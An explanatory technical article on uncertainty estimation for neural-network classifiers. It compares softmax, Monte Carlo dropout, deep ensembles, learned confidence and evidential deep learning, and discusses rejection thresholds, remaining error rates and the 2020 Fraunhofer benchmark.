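# Sampling-free and sampling-based uncertainty estimation in neural networks: rejection, caution and calibration

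## Certainty values, thresholds and the two families of methods

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a neural network's predictions a number that indicates how far to trust it. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs fit a collection of labelled examples. Much of the research concerns classification, where the network assigns an input, often an image, to one class from a fixed list such as pedestrian, cyclist or car. A prediction is false if it differs from the true label.

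A classifier outputs a class for every input, even a blurred photograph or a kind of object absent from its training data. A system that acts on every output therefore also acts on the wrong ones. *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring* (Weiss and Tonella, 2021) proposes adding a supervisor, a component that monitors the network's uncertainty while the system runs and starts a fallback when the uncertainty is too high. For example, a self-driving car might pull over, and a photo service might pass the image to a person.

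Such a supervisor reads the certainty value, a number usually between 0 and 1. Many papers call it confidence. Others use its opposite, uncertainty, which reverses every comparison. For example, *How to teach an AI to question itself*, an explanatory article from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, counts a prediction as certain when its uncertainty is below 20%, which means a certainty value above 0.8.

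### From class scores to a certainty value

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each score, so that every value becomes positive, and then divides each value by the sum of them all, so that together they add up to 1. For K classes with scores z_1 to z_K, the probability of class k is:

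p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the scores are 2.0 for pedestrian, 1.0 for cyclist and 0.1 for car. Softmax gives probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The predicted class is pedestrian because it has the largest probability, and that probability, 0.66, is the softmax certainty of the prediction.

The softmax output can be read as certainty because of how classifiers are trained. They usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true class. The average loss is smallest when the output probabilities match the real frequencies of the classes among inputs of the same kind. If a network achieved this match, 66% of its predictions with a softmax certainty of 0.66 would be correct. In practice, predicted probabilities tend to be biased, as Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) note in *probly*, a paper on a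 software package for uncertainty methods.

A network can become more certain without becoming more accurate. Doubling all three scores in the example leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so the prediction is still pedestrian, but the softmax certainty rises from 0.66 to 0.86. *A survey of uncertainty in deep neural networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2023) describes a known tendency of deeper networks to put too much probability on the top class. Softmax certainty is also the largest of K probabilities, so it cannot be smaller than 1/K. A ten-class network therefore never gives a value below 0.1, however poor the image.

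Weiss and Tonella list two other ways to compute a certainty value from the same probabilities. One is the gap between the two largest, and the other is the entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the classes. The largest probability remains the usual baseline. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) traces its use with a threshold in deep networks to Geifman and El-Yaniv's *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which calls it softmax response.

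### Thresholds, fallbacks and the four outcomes

The system accepts a prediction for input x if its certainty value g(x) is at least a threshold τ, and rejects it otherwise (notation from Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). When the system rejects a prediction, it does not act on it and hands over to the fallback.

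*Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* (Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2020) describes how this could work in automated driving. A safety envelope around the network monitors it continuously and, on detecting a fault, isolates it and switches to a verified safe path. In the paper's example, the network classifies a pedestrian as a static object. This mistake can end in disaster if the network's certainty is high, but low certainty triggers the switch to the safe path, so the car can avoid the collision.

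Every prediction is correct or false, and every prediction is certain (accepted) or uncertain (rejected), which makes four outcomes.

| | Correct prediction | False prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Certain: accepted | The system works as intended | The system acts on an error |
| Uncertain: rejected | The fallback runs without need | The fallback catches an error |

The top right cell is the dangerous one. Henne and colleagues call its share of all predictions the remaining error rate (RER), and the top left cell's share the remaining accuracy rate (RAR). A useful system needs both a low RER and a high RAR. If a network always gave very low certainty values, its RER would be zero, but the system would stay in fallback permanently and do nothing useful.

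An example with invented numbers shows how these rates relate to the other common ones. A network makes 900 correct and 100 false predictions on 1,000 images. With one method of computing certainty values, the system rejects 60 of the false predictions and 90 of the correct ones. With a second, more cautious method, it rejects 90 of the false predictions and 270 of the correct ones.

| Measure | Calculation | No rejection | First method | Second method |
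|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining error rate (RER) | accepted false ÷ all | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| Remaining accuracy rate (RAR) | accepted correct ÷ all | 90% | 81% | 63% |
| Coverage | accepted ÷ all | 100% | 85% | 64% |
| Selective risk | accepted false ÷ accepted | 10% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Rejection rate of false predictions | rejected false ÷ all false | 0% | 60% | 90% |
| Rejection rate of correct predictions | rejected correct ÷ all correct | 0% | 10% | 30% |

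Coverage is the sum of RER and RAR, and selective risk is RER divided by coverage. RER is also the network's plain error rate multiplied by the share of false predictions that are not rejected (10% times 40% for the first method). A network can therefore lower its RER by making fewer errors, even if its certainty values do not improve.

RER and selective risk are easy to confuse because both count accepted errors. Selective risk is the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the system has accepted it, so it is the figure to give a patient whose diagnosis has already passed the threshold. RER is the probability that the next prediction will be both wrong and accepted, before anyone knows whether it will pass. Traub and colleagues make the same distinction between selective risk and what they call generalized risk, which is the same as RER when every error counts equally.

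The difference matters when judging a method, because rejecting predictions at random also lowers the RER. If a system rejected 36% of the 1,000 images at random, it would keep about 64 false predictions and 576 correct ones. Coverage would be 64%, as for the second method, and the RER would fall from 10% to 6.4%, even though random rejection uses no information about which predictions are false. The selective risk would stay at 10%. A fall in RER is therefore little evidence of the quality of the certainty values unless the coverage or the RAR is also known.

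Whether the second method is better than the first depends on the application. The second stops 30 more errors but also rejects 180 more correct predictions, six for every additional error, and sends 360 images to the fallback instead of 150. That might be acceptable in a clinic where a specialist reviews the rejected scans, but a car that braked at every third image would be unusable. The comparison also doesn't show whether the methods differ in more than the scale of their certainty values, because with a higher threshold the first might also reject 90 false and 270 correct predictions. Henne and colleagues therefore plot RAR against RER for a range of thresholds, while Geifman and El-Yaniv use the risk–coverage curve, which shows selective risk at each level of coverage.

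### Noisy data and limited knowledge

A prediction can be uncertain for different reasons, which Weiss and Tonella illustrate with handwritten digits. One image shows a stroke that could be a 1 or a 4. More training examples would not help, because the image does not show which digit the writer intended. This is data uncertainty, or aleatoric uncertainty, and even a perfect model could not predict the answer with certainty. Another image shows the Roman numeral IV. The label is plainly four, but a network that has only seen Arabic numerals has no basis for predicting it. This is model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and shrinks with suitable training data.

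Model uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the inputs in use differ from those in training. For example, weather and lighting change on the road. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions* that medical images vary between hospitals and scanners.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen model and its inputs. For example, fog that hides a pedestrian is irreducible noise for a network that only has a camera, but it may not be for one that also has radar.

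In *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components*, Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues (2020) associate softmax probabilities with data uncertainty and argue that they miss model uncertainty, which often results in false predictions with high certainty, especially under distribution shift. The softmax output of a trained network comes from a single set of weights, so it doesn't show whether other weights that fit the training data equally well would give a different answer for an unfamiliar image.

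### Sampling-based and sampling-free methods

Sampling-based methods measure disagreement between predictions directly. Arnez and colleagues define them as methods that take several predictions for the same input and derive the uncertainty from them, whereas sampling-free methods need only one predictive output.

The two best-known sampling-based methods are Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times on the same image, each time with a different random set of units switched off. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights and runs each one once on the image. Both methods average the class probabilities over all the predictions, and the largest average can serve as the certainty value. When the predictions disagree about the class, the averaged probability is spread over several classes, so the largest average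 is lower.

Learned confidence and evidential deep learning are sampling-free methods that need one forward pass. Learned confidence gives the network a second output, trained to estimate how far the first can be trusted. Evidential deep learning replaces the softmax layer so that the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution (a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities). These parameters represent the amount of evidence for each class.

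The number of passes matters because each one takes computing time. Arnez and colleagues note that an ensemble's computing time and number of parameters grow in proportion to the number of networks. Parallel processing can offset the delay, but Weiss and Tonella warn that hardware with limited resources may not allow it. Lambert and colleagues also divide methods for medical imaging into sampling and single-step methods, because slow analysis fits badly into clinical routine.

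Deep ensembles count as sampling-based even though they make no random draws when in use. Their networks are fixed after training, so the same image gives the same result every time. Arnez and colleagues explain that each network's weights are like one sample from the distribution of weights that are plausible given the training data. The randomness comes from the starting weights each network receives before training. Gillis and Trappenberg instead place deep ensembles among methods with explicit members, which are deterministic in use, and reserve "posterior sampling" for methods such as Monte Carlo dropout that draw at random for each input. Their scheme is better for explaining how a method works, but deep ensembles belong with Monte Carlo dropout when comparing the computation needed for a prediction, because both require multiple passes.

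Plain softmax needs one pass and one network, so it is sampling-free, and Henne and colleagues list it that way. *LUVLi Face Alignment* (Kumar, Marks and colleagues, 2020), a paper on locating facial features, uses the term more narrowly for methods with two outputs, one for the estimate and one for its uncertainty, which excludes plain softmax. The definition affects how one reads the 2020 benchmark by Henne and colleagues. They reported markedly lower certainty values for sampling-free methods, but those values came from learned confidence and evidential deep learning. They explicitly excluded softmax from that description, so using a single pass does not by itself make a method cautious.

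Methods that confine the sampling to the last layer are the hardest to classify. Last-layer Laplace approximation takes a trained network and replaces the fixed weights of its final layer with a Gaussian distribution around them. The spectral-normalized Gaussian process (SNGP) uses an output layer that accounts for an input's distance from the training data. With either method, the image passes once through the body of the network, where most of the computation usually takes place. The system can then draw many sets of last-layer weights and average the results, or approximate the average with a formula, without sampling. Gillis and Trappenberg list both methods under both sampling and closed-form prediction, with the formula as the default. Both are sampling-free when they use the formula. If they use random draws, they are sampling-based in the sense of Arnez and colleagues, since they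 combine several predictions into one value, but they avoid most of the computation that sampling-based methods usually require.

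## The 2020 benchmark that reported the contrast

The claim that sampling-free methods give much lower certainty values comes from a benchmark by Henne and colleagues, four researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich. Earlier comparisons had mostly looked at calibration, or at how methods handle inputs unlike the training data. The Munich group wanted to know how many errors remain when a system uses each method to reject uncertain predictions, and how many correct predictions the system loses. They presented the paper in New York in February 2020 at SafeAI, an AI safety workshop held alongside the AAAI conference. The paper shared the workshop's best paper award, which participants decided by vote (SafeAI, 2020).

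### Five methods, two networks and three datasets

The benchmark compares Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential deep learning with a plain softmax baseline. All five classify images from three datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits in ten classes, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes such as automobile, truck and dog. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark contains 43 kinds of sign and is the only one of the three that comes from driving.

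Henne and colleagues trained two networks on each dataset, a small convolutional network with six layers and VGG16, a deeper standard architecture with far more weights. Both had dropout layers, which switch off each unit with a probability of 0.5. Learned confidence and evidential deep learning required changes to the last layers and the loss function, while the other three methods kept the ordinary softmax output. All results come from test images that were not used for training or for choosing settings.

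The benchmark tested both sampling-based methods with different numbers of samples. Deep ensembles gave good results with five networks and slightly better ones with seven, but adding more did not help. Monte Carlo dropout gave good results with 10 to 20 passes and improved a little more with 100. The main comparison uses seven networks and 100 passes to show each method at its best. The dropout results therefore require running the network 100 times per image, which may be too slow for a real-time system.

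For each method, the researchers moved the threshold from 0 towards 1 in steps of 0.005 and calculated the RER and RAR at each of the 200 settings. The table shows what they compared and the resulting certainty values on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Passes per image | Network in the main comparison | Certainty values on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | Six-layer | Often too high, none below 0.2 |
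| Monte Carlo dropout | 100 | Six-layer | Well calibrated at the upper end, none below 0.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 7 | Six-layer | Best calibrated, some low values |
| Learned confidence | 1 | VGG16 | Often too low, whole range from 0 to 1 |
| Evidential deep learning | 1 | Six-layer | Often too low, whole range from 0 to 1 |

### Remaining errors and remaining accuracy

Deep ensembles had the best trade-off between RER and RAR on all three datasets, though the room for improvement depended on how difficult the images were.

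On CIFAR-10, the hardest dataset, the RER could fall from almost 12% to 2% if the RAR was allowed to fall to 75%. Henne and colleagues do not name the method behind these figures, but it was presumably the deep ensemble, since it had the best curve. If the initial error rate is rounded to 12%, the system would reject about 83% of the false predictions and 15% of the correct ones. It would accept 77% of all images and be wrong on 2.6% of those. Rejecting the same number of images at random would lower the RER only to 9.2%, so the certainty values clearly helped identify false predictions. Learned confidence was a strong second on this dataset, and evidential deep learning did almost as well as Monte Carlo dropout.

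On MNIST the RER was already low, at 0.3%, and could fall to less than 0.1% with only a slight loss of RAR. Monte Carlo dropout could lower it further, but the RAR then dropped by almost four percentage points. On the standard MNIST test set of 10,000 images, that would mean rejecting nearly 400 correct predictions to catch a few of the last ten or so errors. The researchers warn against reading much into the MNIST results, because the differences often involve only a handful of images.

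Learned confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and softmax performed similarly on the traffic signs, where softmax did better than the researchers had expected. But the softmax curve stopped early, while the other methods could reach a lower RER. This is probably because the highest threshold was 0.995, so the system accepted every false prediction with a softmax certainty above that value. Thresholds even closer to 1 might have extended the curve.

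In 2021, part of the group discussed the benchmark in a white paper, *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*. Henne, Gansloser and colleagues ranked Monte Carlo dropout last on the traffic signs, which would put it behind plain softmax despite its 100 passes per image.

### Calibration and the lowest certainty values

To measure calibration, Henne and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10 predictions into ten intervals by certainty value and calculated the share of correct predictions in each. For deep ensembles, this share was close to the certainty value over much of the range. Softmax values often exceeded the share of correct predictions. Learned confidence and evidential deep learning had the opposite problem, since many of their low-certainty predictions were correct.

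The contrast appears in a second set of plots, which show the shares of correct and false predictions that the system rejects at each threshold. With learned confidence and evidential deep learning, even a low threshold rejected the great majority of the false predictions, along with some of the correct ones. With softmax and the two sampling-based methods, the system rejected nothing until the threshold reached about 0.3. Above that, the share of false predictions rejected rose much faster than the share of correct ones, and the gap was widest at around 0.8.

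The paper is not quite consistent about how low the values go. Its description of the rejection plots gives a lower limit of 0.3 for softmax and both sampling-based methods, but its conclusion says that sampling-based methods "almost never" give values below 0.2, and the calibration plot includes some low values for deep ensembles. These statements are compatible if such values are very rare, because one or two predictions can produce a point in a calibration plot but would be invisible in a plot of rejection rates. The plots may also come from different datasets. The caption of the rejection plots doesn't name the dataset, but it cannot be the traffic signs, because the plots include evidential deep learning, which the researchers left out of their traffic-sign results.

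The rate at which the cautious methods reject correct predictions is harder to determine. The paper's conclusion calls this rate "fairly low". The white paper by Henne and colleagues calls both methods "highly underconfident" and adds that this benefits safety but severely reduces the network's performance. Neither document supports its description with a rejection rate at a stated threshold. Both descriptions could be true at different thresholds, but a designer would need the rates to decide whether the loss is acceptable.

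### One threshold or the whole curve

In the benchmark, the cautious methods reject more false predictions than deep ensembles at a fixed low threshold, but deep ensembles have the better trade-off between RER and RAR across all thresholds. At a threshold of 0.3, for example, a system with a deep ensemble accepts practically everything, while a system with learned confidence rejects most of its errors. The two results are compatible because the trade-off comparison isn't tied to one threshold, so each method can be used at the threshold that suits it.

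Three invented predictions show why the two comparisons can differ. Two are correct, with certainty values of 0.9 and 0.6, and the third is false, with a value of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.4, the system accepts all three. Squaring the values before applying the threshold changes them to 0.81, 0.36 and 0.25, so the system rejects the false prediction and one of the correct ones. The squared values look more cautious but contain no new information, because a threshold of 0.63 on the original values would have led to the same decisions. Squaring leaves the curve of RAR against RER unchanged and only moves the points at which the thresholds sample it.

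A low threshold therefore disadvantages methods with high certainty values, and raising the threshold removes the disadvantage. Henne and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that deep ensembles reject most false predictions at many thresholds above 0.2. They also see an advantage in the cautious methods' wide spread of values, because it gives finer control over the trade-off. This is convenient when someone sets the threshold by hand, but it is a weak reason to prefer a method, because a designer can also place thresholds more finely where a method's values are close together.

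The curves don't isolate the quality of the certainty values, because the RER also depends on accuracy. The white paper by Henne and colleagues describes ensembles as a well-known way to improve accuracy, so the deep ensemble's better curve may come partly from making fewer errors. Deep ensembles gave the best combination of accepted errors and accepted correct predictions in the benchmark, which is what matters to a system designer. But the results don't show how much of that came from higher accuracy and how much from better ranking of predictions by certainty.

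### Limits of the comparison

In their conclusion, Henne and colleagues refer to "the sampling-free approaches" in general and drop their earlier exception for plain softmax. In their results, however, the two cautious methods differed from the other three in training, with a different output and loss function. The other three all used softmax outputs, either directly or averaged. The experiment therefore gives more reason to look for the cause of the low values in the outputs and losses than in the number of passes.

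The networks also differed between methods. The researchers used the six-layer network for most of the comparison because it is faster and closer in size to the networks in embedded systems. Learned confidence worked considerably better with VGG16, so they used VGG16 for that method. (The white paper attributes the whole trade-off plot to the six-layer network, but the original paper explains the choice of VGG16 and is probably the better guide.)

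This difference is unlikely to explain the low certainty values. The softmax output of VGG16 was more overconfident than that of the small network, so greater depth alone raised the values. Evidential deep learning also gave low values, apparently with the small network. The difference matters more for the ranking of the methods and for any conclusion about speed. Learned confidence ranked second on CIFAR-10 with a much larger network than its competitors. One pass through VGG16 might take as much computation as seven passes through the small network, and the researchers report no running times. The argument for using learned confidence on weak hardware therefore relies on the number of passes, even though the method worked less well with the kind of network such hardware can run.

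Monte Carlo dropout had the opposite problem. With VGG16, its passes gave almost the same output on all three datasets, even after the researchers added more dropout layers. They suspect that such a large network learns many redundant paths to the same answer when the images are small and fairly easy, so switching off some units changes little. When the passes agree, their average is close to the output of a single pass, so the white paper reports that dropout with VGG16 performed much like plain softmax. A user could run 100 passes and gain almost nothing, so it is worth checking first whether the passes differ.

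Evidential deep learning performed so poorly on the traffic signs with both networks that the researchers left those results out. The white paper by Henne and colleagues attributes the poor results to unstable training and reports that the group solved the problem in a later benchmark. In the 2020 paper, however, the evidence on this method comes from two datasets of ten classes each, and the traffic-sign curves alone do not show that the method failed.

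Henne and colleagues give one curve per method, without repeated training runs or error bars. Chance could affect the results through both the choice of test images and the training. If a method leaves 10 errors among 10,000 MNIST images, that number would typically vary by about 3 between test sets of the same size, so a method with 7 errors may be no better. This variation matters less on CIFAR-10, where an RER of 2% means about 200 errors among 10,000 images and the typical variation is about 14. Training adds variation because a network retrained from different starting weights makes different errors. The researchers mention this as a possible reason for the small differences on MNIST, but measuring the effect would require repeated runs. The large gaps in the benchmark, such as the one between the cautious methods and the rest at low thresholds, are less likely to be due to chance than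 the order of methods whose curves nearly touch.

The test images were also of the same kind as the training images, so the benchmark doesn't cover distribution shift. The group studied unfamiliar inputs in a follow-up the same year, *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2020), and concluded that uncertainty methods alone could not detect them reliably.

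### The proposal to combine two methods

Henne and colleagues rate deep ensembles and learned confidence as the two best methods overall. They propose combining them to get the calibration and general performance of an ensemble along with the very low values that learned confidence gives to false predictions. They did not test the idea or describe how to calculate the combined value. One option would be to give every network in the ensemble a second output for its confidence and average these outputs. That would still take several passes per image, so the combination would lose the speed advantage of learned confidence.

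The two strengths are also hard to combine. If a system gives many predictions a value of 0.1 and half of them are correct, those values are badly calibrated, even if they help reject errors. A combined method could keep both strengths only if it gave very low values almost exclusively to false predictions. In the benchmark, learned confidence did not do this, because it also gave low values to some correct predictions.

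For CIFAR-10, Fraunhofer suggests deep ensembles if enough computing power is available and learned confidence otherwise. It finds the results on the other two datasets less clear and does not name a best method for every use. The group's next step was to adapt deep ensembles to object detection, where a network must also locate each object in the image, and to reduce the computation the ensembles need.

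## Why sampling-based methods report high certainty values

Henne and colleagues found that Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles almost never gave certainty values below 0.2 to 0.3. They measured certainty as the largest averaged softmax probability, which is low only if individual passes spread their probability over many classes or different passes predict different classes.

### Monte Carlo dropout step by step

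Dropout was originally a training technique to stop networks from memorising their training data. For each training example, it sets the outputs of a random set of units to zero, so the network can't depend too heavily on any one unit. In ordinary use, dropout is off, so all units are active, and scaled-down weights compensate for the larger number of active units.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on when the network is in use. The system then averages the softmax outputs of T random passes for every class k:

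p̄_k = (p_k,1 + p_k,2 + … + p_k,T) / T

The class with the largest average is the prediction. The method works with any network trained with dropout, because it does not change the network.

The justification comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian prediction averages over all possible sets of weights instead of using just one, and gives more influence to sets that are more plausible given the training data. Calculating this average exactly is impossible for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting a simpler distribution that approximates the true distribution over weights for a probabilistic model called a deep Gaussian process. Each random pass then uses one set of weights drawn from the simpler distribution.

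They demonstrated the effect with a small network trained on MNIST. They rotated an image of the digit 1 in steps to make 12 images, and ran each one through the network 100 times. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the rest. For the images in the middle, the probability of a class could vary from nearly 0 to nearly 1 between passes. They suggest that the system should ask a person for the label in such cases.

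Averaging the probabilities after the softmax gives a different result from averaging the raw scores before it. Suppose there are two classes, and the raw score of the first is ahead by 6 in one pass and behind by 2 in another. The two passes give the first class probabilities of 0.998 and 0.12, which average to 0.56. Averaging the raw scores first would give a lead of 2 and a probability of 0.88, which hides most of the disagreement. An ordinary pass with all units active is closer to this second calculation, so it can give a higher certainty than the average of many random passes.

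### Deep ensembles step by step

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks instead. They recommend five networks of the same design, each starting from different random weights and seeing the training examples in a different random order. The loss should be a proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the true probabilities the best expected score, such as cross-entropy. An optional step adds training images altered slightly to increase the network's loss, so that its predictions change more smoothly between similar images.

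In use, the system averages the networks' probabilities with the same formula as for Monte Carlo dropout.

Every network trains on the full dataset. Older ensemble methods often gave each network a random sample drawn with replacement, but such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made the results worse. The networks therefore differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples. This can be enough because many different sets of weights fit the training data well. *Evaluating Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Robust Computer Vision* explains that training from different starting points is likely to end at different solutions.

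The ensemble also makes fewer errors than a single network. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error rate of 22.2% with one network, 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten.

Researchers disagree about whether deep ensembles are a Bayesian method. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present theirs as a non-Bayesian alternative, but Gustafsson and colleagues argue that it approximates the same average as Monte Carlo dropout, with weights from a different source. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), deep ensembles have little acceptance as Bayesian, and they work by training several models and checking how consistent the predictions are. It is safer to read the certainty value as a measure of this consistency, because five networks may miss many other solutions that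 fit the data equally well.

### Why the averages stay high

The first reason is that averaged probabilities still add up to 1, so the largest average, like softmax certainty, cannot be lower than 1/K for K classes. This minimum is 0.023 for the 43 traffic signs and 0.1 for ten classes.

The values in the benchmark stayed well above 0.1, so the floor alone doesn't explain them. A value below 0.2 requires the probability to be spread over at least six classes, because five classes with less than 0.2 each can't add up to 1. A value below 0.3 requires at least four. Most images that confuse a network resemble only a few classes. If a photograph could equally well show a cat or a dog, the certainty value is about 0.5, and an even split between three classes gives 0.33.

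Training also makes a wide spread unlikely. The cross-entropy loss on a training example keeps falling as the probability of the true class approaches 1, so training pushes the score of that class away from the others. A small lead is enough to keep the certainty value above 0.2. If one of ten classes has a raw score that is d higher than each of the others, its softmax probability is:

1 / (1 + 9e^(−d))

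A lead of 0.81 gives a value of 0.2, and a lead of 3 gives 0.69. With 43 classes, a lead of 2.35 gives a value of 0.2, so low values are easier to reach when there are more classes.

Averaging could still produce low values, but only if the passes disagreed to an extreme degree. Suppose each of seven networks, the number in the benchmark's main comparison, puts all its probability on one class. If two predict the same class, that class's average probability is 2/7, or about 0.29. A value below 0.2 would require all seven to predict different classes. With 100 dropout passes of this kind, it would require each class to be predicted in fewer than 20 passes.

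In practice, passes agree on most images, so averaging usually changes little. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (2017) compared two independently trained networks on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. When the first network gave its prediction a high probability, the second tended to predict the same class, whether or not that class was correct. Agreement therefore keeps certainty values high for some false predictions as well as correct ones.

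### Averaging lowers certainty compared with a single network

These explanations could suggest that sampling raises certainty values, but it usually lowers them. In this invented example, three networks classify the same image:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Network 2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Network 3 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
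| Average of the three | 0.63 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.63 |

The three networks have an average certainty of 0.80 when used separately. The ensemble's certainty is 0.63 because network 3 contributes its 0.20 for class A instead of its 0.70 for class B.

Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, state that an ensemble is never more certain than its members are on average. This is because no member can give the ensemble's predicted class a higher probability than it gives its own predicted class. If all members predict the same class, the ensemble's certainty equals their average certainty. For example, if two networks predict class A with certainties of 0.9 and 0.6, the ensemble's certainty is 0.75.

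The rule concerns the average over members, so an ensemble can still be more certain than a particular member, such as the second network in the last example. For Monte Carlo dropout, the rule compares the average with the individual random passes and doesn't cover an ordinary pass with all units active.

Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, trained 30 networks on each of three image datasets and found that the averaged predictions were consistently less certain than those of the individual networks. They found a similar effect with Monte Carlo dropout. For two-class problems, they also showed mathematically that the more the networks differ, the further confidence falls relative to the prediction error. Averaging helps if the individual networks are overconfident, but it can make the predictions too cautious if the networks are already well calibrated.

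The benchmark results fit this pattern, since the deep ensemble was less overconfident than plain softmax. The certainty values of sampling-based methods are therefore high only relative to those of learned confidence and evidential deep learning. Plain softmax tends to produce even higher values.

### Other scores from the same passes

The largest averaged probability is one way to summarise the passes. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) compares several others. These all measure uncertainty, so a system rejects predictions with high scores.

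Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged probabilities:

H(p̄) = −(p̄_1 log p̄_1 + … + p̄_K log p̄_K)

It is zero if one class has all the probability and largest if all classes are equally likely. The same formula can be applied to each pass separately. The average of these results is the expected entropy, which shows how uncertain the passes are individually. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy gives the mutual information:

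mutual information = H(p̄) − average of H(p_t) over the T passes

Mutual information measures how much the passes disagree, and it is zero if they all give the same probabilities. Variance measures disagreement more directly, as the spread of each class's probability across the passes, averaged over the classes.

The next table gives these scores for three images. The disputed image is the one from the previous example, and the entropies use natural logarithms.

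| Image | Output of the three networks | Largest average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | All give 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | All give 0.63, 0.28, 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Disputed | They disagree | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

With a threshold of 0.7 on the largest average, the system rejects both the ambiguous and the disputed image. If it instead rejects images with mutual information above 0.1, it accepts the ambiguous one. Accepting it is a poor choice if the aim is to catch false predictions, because even an ideal classifier would often be wrong on such an image. Mutual information is more useful for finding images unlike the training data.

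Smith and Gal showed this difference by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to create plausible digits halfway between two classes. They also overlaid the pixels of two digits, which gave images unlike any real digit. Predictive entropy was high for both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous, but mutual information peaked clearly only for the overlaid images.

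The choice mattered even more in their experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. They altered some images slightly to make the network predict the wrong class, then tested whether each score was higher for altered images than for unaltered ones. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. With one attack, mutual information scored 0.73 and predictive entropy only 0.07. The altered image had the lower entropy in about 93% of pairs of one altered and one unaltered image, so rejecting images with high entropy would have removed mostly unaltered ones. The attack lowers entropy because it raises the probability of the wrong class, which concentrates the distribution. Mutual information was also unreliable, scoring only 0.56 against a simpler attack of the same strength.

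Variance and mutual information usually lead to similar decisions. Smith and Gal showed that variance is, up to a constant factor, the first term in a series expansion of mutual information. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) found that mutual information and the standard deviation ranked test samples very similarly for ensembles and Bayesian networks, with rank correlations (Kendall's tau) between 0.86 and 0.98.

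Entropy and variance can differ much more. *Effective Resistance and Graph Neural Network Reliability in Tissue-Specific Interactomes* (2026) compared both scores with the loss on individual predictions about biological interaction networks. The rank correlation with loss was 0.84 to 0.89 for entropy and 0.30 to 0.53 for dropout variance. The paper attributes this gap to variance peaking at probabilities near one half, while the largest losses come from confident errors. But the entropy of a yes-or-no prediction also peaks at one half, so this can't fully explain the gap. Part of entropy's high correlation may be automatic, because entropy and loss both fall as the probability of the predicted class rises when a yes-or-no prediction is correct. So the correlation doesn't show how well entropy identifies errors.

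A description such as "Monte Carlo dropout with a threshold" is incomplete unless it names the score the threshold applies to. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (2022) treats expected entropy, mutual information and the largest averaged raw score as separate confidence scores, even though all three can be computed from the same dropout passes.

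### When the passes fail to disagree

Averaging can reveal an error only if some of the passes differ. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by training networks on MNIST digits and then showing them a mixture of digits and letters. Every prediction for a letter had to be wrong, so it should have had a low certainty value. With Monte Carlo dropout, many of these predictions had high values, and accuracy remained low even among predictions above a high certainty threshold. Deep ensembles were much more robust.

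A likely reason is that dropout only explores variations of one trained network. To look for weaknesses, Smith and Gal generated images across the range of an autoencoder trained on MNIST and found regions where the images were meaningless but the dropout network was very certain. It confidently classified one of these images as a 2. In their view, the random passes stay close to one solution and miss others that fit the training data. Combining several dropout networks with different starting weights removed some of these regions.

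Separately trained networks can differ more, which may also explain why ensembles did better in a harder test by Gustafsson and colleagues. They trained networks on computer-generated street scenes to label every pixel of an image and to estimate distances, then tested them on real scenes. Ensembles consistently gave more reliable uncertainty estimates than Monte Carlo dropout.

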